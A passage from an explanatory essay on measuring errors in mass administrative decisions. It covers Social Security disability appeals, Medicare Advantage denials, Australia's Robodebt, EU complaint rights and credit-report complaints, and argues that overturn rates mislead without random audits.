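A failed appeal also does not establish that the refusal was right. The inspector general estimated that, of about 620,000 people who appealed to the Council or the courts between 2014 and 2020, about 147,000 were receiving benefits because of the appeal and another 210,000 because the agency had approved a later claim. Many of those approved on a later claim had probably become sicker in the meantime, but some may have been eligible all along.

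### What independent reviewers found

*Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimated that a typical claim's chance of success could differ by as much as 46 percentage points depending on which judge heard it. The gap narrowed by 5 points between 2007 and 2015. Officials credited better training and quality reviews, which is plausible, but every judge worked under the new arrangements, so there was no comparison group.

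The agency's inspector general found a bigger change among a smaller group, judges who decided unusually many cases and approved most of them. The share of their reviewed decisions with quality problems fell from 66% in 2010 to 28% in 2013. The agency had also restricted how many cases it assigned to some judges, so feedback wasn't the only possible cause.

GAO found that the agency had never formally evaluated "How MI Doing?" and didn't track which judges used it. Managers judged quality partly by the "agree rate", the share of a judge's appealed decisions in which the Council found no error. This measure covered less than a quarter of judges' work. Managers seemed more concerned with speed than with quality. Of about 1,330 written directives they issued to judges between 2007 and 2016, 95% were about timeliness and about 2% were about following policy.

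The agency eventually reviewed a national sample of both awards and refusals in 2019, a check that appeals can't replace. The results were consistent with those of its other quality reviews. GAO had also recommended that the agency publish measures of accuracy, but that recommendation was still open in January 2026. The agency pointed to public data on how many claims each judge approves and how long hearing offices take, neither of which shows whether the decisions were right.

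Judges also need a way to give feedback to the Council, because the Council makes mistakes and a system that treated every remand as correct would ignore their objections. Judges can challenge a remand they consider wrong, but they did so only 22 times in 2020 and told the agency that their objections got no meaningful response. After the agency overhauled the challenge process, they sent 110 challenges in most of the following year.

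### A random test at the veterans' appeals board

The best evidence on whether checking decisions improves them comes from another agency, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, the Board picked 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions at random and sent them to a team of lawyers. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it.

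*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the outcomes of reviewed and unreviewed decisions in nearly 600,000 cases. Because the Board chose drafts for review at random, any difference in outcomes could be attributed to the review. Veterans appealed reviewed decisions about as often as unreviewed ones, and the courts reversed both about as often.

Internal records suggested an explanation. The Board used the same reviews to calculate an accuracy score, and the researchers concluded that meeting its target for that score conflicted with correcting errors. Each error the lawyers recorded lowered the score, so a lenient review improved it without changing the decision. An insurer would create the same conflict if it asked one team both to find its wrongful denials and to prove to regulators that it had few.

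The experiment tested corrections to single drafts, so it doesn't show that Social Security's method of classifying errors and changing training or rules would fail. The Board seems to have done less of that. GAO later found that the Board hadn't fully assessed the underlying causes of its most common errors.

### Medicare Advantage appeals in 2024 and 2025

Private Medicare insurers receive far more appeals than either agency, but their public records contain much less about each one. KFF reports that in 2024 they refused all or part of 4.1 million requests, 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals. By the calculation used earlier for unexamined denials, between 9% and 98% of all refusals were wrong.

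KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives an overturn rate of 67% for 2025, based on figures that a new federal rule required insurers to post on their websites. The previous year's figure was much higher, but it measures something different.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Counts reported to regulators | Percentages posted by insurers |
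| Insurers | All | The six largest, with 69% of members |
| Requests | All | Non-urgent only |
| Overall figure | Share of all appeals | Average weighted by membership |
| Overturned | 80.7% | 67% |

The weighting alone could account for a difference this large. Suppose two insurers have equal numbers of members. One receives 1,000 appeals and reverses 90% of the denials, while the other receives 100 and reverses 40%. Together they reverse 940 of the 1,100 appealed denials, or 85%, but an average weighted by membership gives 65%.

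Weighting by membership has a similar effect on the real figures, giving Kaiser Permanente's low overturn rate far more influence than weighting by appeals would. Kaiser, which mostly runs its own hospitals, had the lowest overturn rate in both years, at 51% and 40%. In 2024 its members sought permission less often than other insurers' members and appealed only 1.6% of denials. Even if Kaiser had refused requests at the highest rate of any insurer, it would have received less than a tenth as many appeals per member as the average. The drop from 80.7% to 67% is not evidence that insurers became less willing to reverse their decisions or that their first decisions improved.

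Overturn rates are also a poor way to compare types of insurance. In 2025 the large insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Unlike insurers in those two programs, a Medicare Advantage insurer that upholds a denial must send the case to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this leads Medicare Advantage insurers to review the first appeal more carefully. If so, their higher overturn rate partly reflects a better appeal process.

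Denial rates can mislead in a similar way. UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests for advance approval in 2024 and Elevance refused 4.2%, but Elevance required approval so much more often that each refused about 13 requests per 100 members.

### Checking denials that nobody appealed

In April 2022 the same inspector general published a study that didn't depend on appeals. Doctors and coding experts examined a random sample of 250 requests for treatment that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13% of such refusals were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules.

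Insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that patients appealed that year. Treating this overturn rate as the error rate would have overstated the error rate about sixfold. The two figures are based on slightly different definitions of an error, since an insurer may reverse a denial because of new paperwork, but the gap is much too large for that alone to explain. It suggests that patients and doctors mostly appeal the denials they have the best chance of overturning, as Shavell's argument predicts.

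The audit also found causes that don't appear in the appeal statistics. Some insurers had applied conditions that aren't in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others had asked for more documents when the file already contained enough. Retraining reviewers might fix the second problem, but reviewers who impose an invalid condition may be correctly following their employer's rules, in which case those rules have to change.

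A federal rule that took effect in June 2023 requires Medicare Advantage insurers to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare where such criteria exist. The published figures show no clear effect. The denial rate fell from 7.4% in 2022 to 6.4% in 2023, then rose to 7.7% in 2024, and the overturn rate stayed above 80%. The figures don't show which treatments insurers refused or why. Medicare began collecting data by type of service from some plans in 2026 and expects to include all plans in 2027.

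Appeal records also don't show which denials involved software. In 2023, plaintiffs accused UnitedHealth in a lawsuit of using an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off nursing care for elderly patients, and claimed that the algorithm had a 90% error rate. They inferred this rate from the share of appealed denials that reviewers had reversed, but they also said that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those numbers, the share of all denials that were wrongful could be anything from about 0.2% to nearly 100%. UnitedHealth said that the tool guides care and doesn't make coverage decisions. A random audit that recorded the algorithm's prediction beside the final decision could help show how often denials are wrong and whether the algorithm influences them.

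### Robodebt and the rulings that changed nothing

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an agency can lose appeals without changing its system. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used software to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Their entitlement depended on what they had earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied totals for longer periods. If someone didn't produce payslips or other evidence, the software could spread the total evenly over the fortnights and treat the average as actual income.

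Suppose a student has no work for 13 fortnights and correctly claims benefits, then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the next 13. The student's income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat that $1,000 as unreported income for every fortnight the student was on benefits, and issue a demand for repayment.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt, and he later decided other cases the same way. The department didn't challenge the rulings before a higher body, where a decision would have been public, and it continued to use averaging on other people. It relied on averaging alone until November 2019, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court. The government later repaid or cancelled more than A$1 billion of debts.

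An agency that corrects only the cases it loses on appeal can keep making the same errors at little cost. If it raises 1,000 debts of $2,000 each, and only 20 people appeal and all win, it gives up $40,000 and keeps the other 98% of the $2 million, despite an overturn rate of 100%.

Unlike most reversals, Carney's rulings concerned the method itself. If averaging couldn't prove one person's debt, it couldn't prove any other debt based on averaging alone. An organisation that counts overturned decisions without recording the reasons can't distinguish a ruling like this from one based on a missing payslip.

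In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the scheme criticised the department's failure to act on the tribunal's decisions. It recommended a system for identifying rulings that raise significant legal or policy questions and bringing them to the heads of the responsible departments. It also recommended publishing important decisions from the tribunal's first level. The Appeals Council's heat maps were designed to find common errors and would barely show a single ruling against a method, so an agency needs both heat maps and a system for flagging significant rulings.

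### Complaint rights in EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users two ways to dispute platforms' decisions about online content. Article 20 requires all but the smallest platforms to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. The platform can't leave complaints entirely to software, and it must reverse the decision if the complaint is justified. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform must cooperate in good faith but isn't bound by the ruling. These rules have applied to most platforms since February 2024.

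Content moderation complaints, unlike health insurance appeals, can reveal both kinds of error, because users can object when a platform removes their post or leaves up a post they reported. The platform still needs random audits to find mistakes that nobody disputes.

Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive, how many decisions they reverse, and how often they carry out the independent bodies' rulings, since compliance is voluntary. These bodies' overturn rates can overstate how often platforms were wrong, because they can include default rulings. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, has ruled for users by default in many cases because the platform never sent it the disputed content. Suppose a body decides 100 disputes. It examines 50, finds that the platform was wrong in 30 of them, and rules for the user by default in the other 50. Its overturn rate is 80%,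 but the platform was wrong in only 60% of the cases that the body examined. If the platform trained its moderation software on all 80 reversals, it would include 50 cases in which the body never examined the post.

Other EU laws cover automated decisions more generally. Since May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right to contest certain decisions made entirely by software and to have a person review them. The AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of its rules. It also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that significantly affects them relies on certain high-risk systems, including some used for benefits and credit. The Act's main duties for those systems start in December 2027.

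None of these rights requires a company to change its system's objective when complaints reveal a pattern. But an explanation can make complaints more informative. Someone who knows that a lender relied on an outdated address can report that error instead of just saying that the refusal seems wrong.

### A flood of complaints about credit reports

In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint database has grown so fast that its totals have become hard to interpret. The bureau received about 1.7 million complaints in 2023 and more than 3 million in 2024, mostly about the companies that compile credit reports. Lenders use these reports in automated decisions, so an error in one can lead to many wrongful refusals.

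Some of the growth comes from credit repair firms, which charge people to dispute bad entries on their credit reports. These firms often send nearly identical letters for many customers, including some that dispute genuine debts. The credit reporting companies say that such letters make real complaints harder to find. But the bureau reported in January 2022 that the three largest companies had been dismissing complaints because they suspected a third party of writing them. The companies had reported giving relief in nearly 25% of the 2019 complaints the bureau examined, but in less than 2% of those from 2021. The dismissed complaints could easily have included some from people who had found real errors and copied a template from the internet.

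AI has made it easier to write a convincing complaint. In a 2025 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that language models had helped write about 18% of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by late 2024. Their method uses word patterns to estimate the share across many documents, so it can't reliably identify which complaints were written with AI. It also can't show whether a complaint is true, since someone who struggles with formal English may use a chatbot to describe a real error clearly.

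A popular app for writing complaints could undermine methods that infer harm from the number of reports, such as Dai and colleagues' test for unequal harm. An administrator who uses the test has to assume a limit on how much more readily one group reports than others, and the app could make that limit wrong within weeks.

Deleting every complaint that looks copied or machine-written would silence the people who most need help to complain. A bureau could instead group complaints about the same account or event, so that ten letters about one account count once, and then investigate a random sample from each group of similar texts. If 40 of 200 sampled template letters describe real errors, the template is a poor sign of an error in any particular case, but 10,000 such letters would still include about 2,000 valid complaints.
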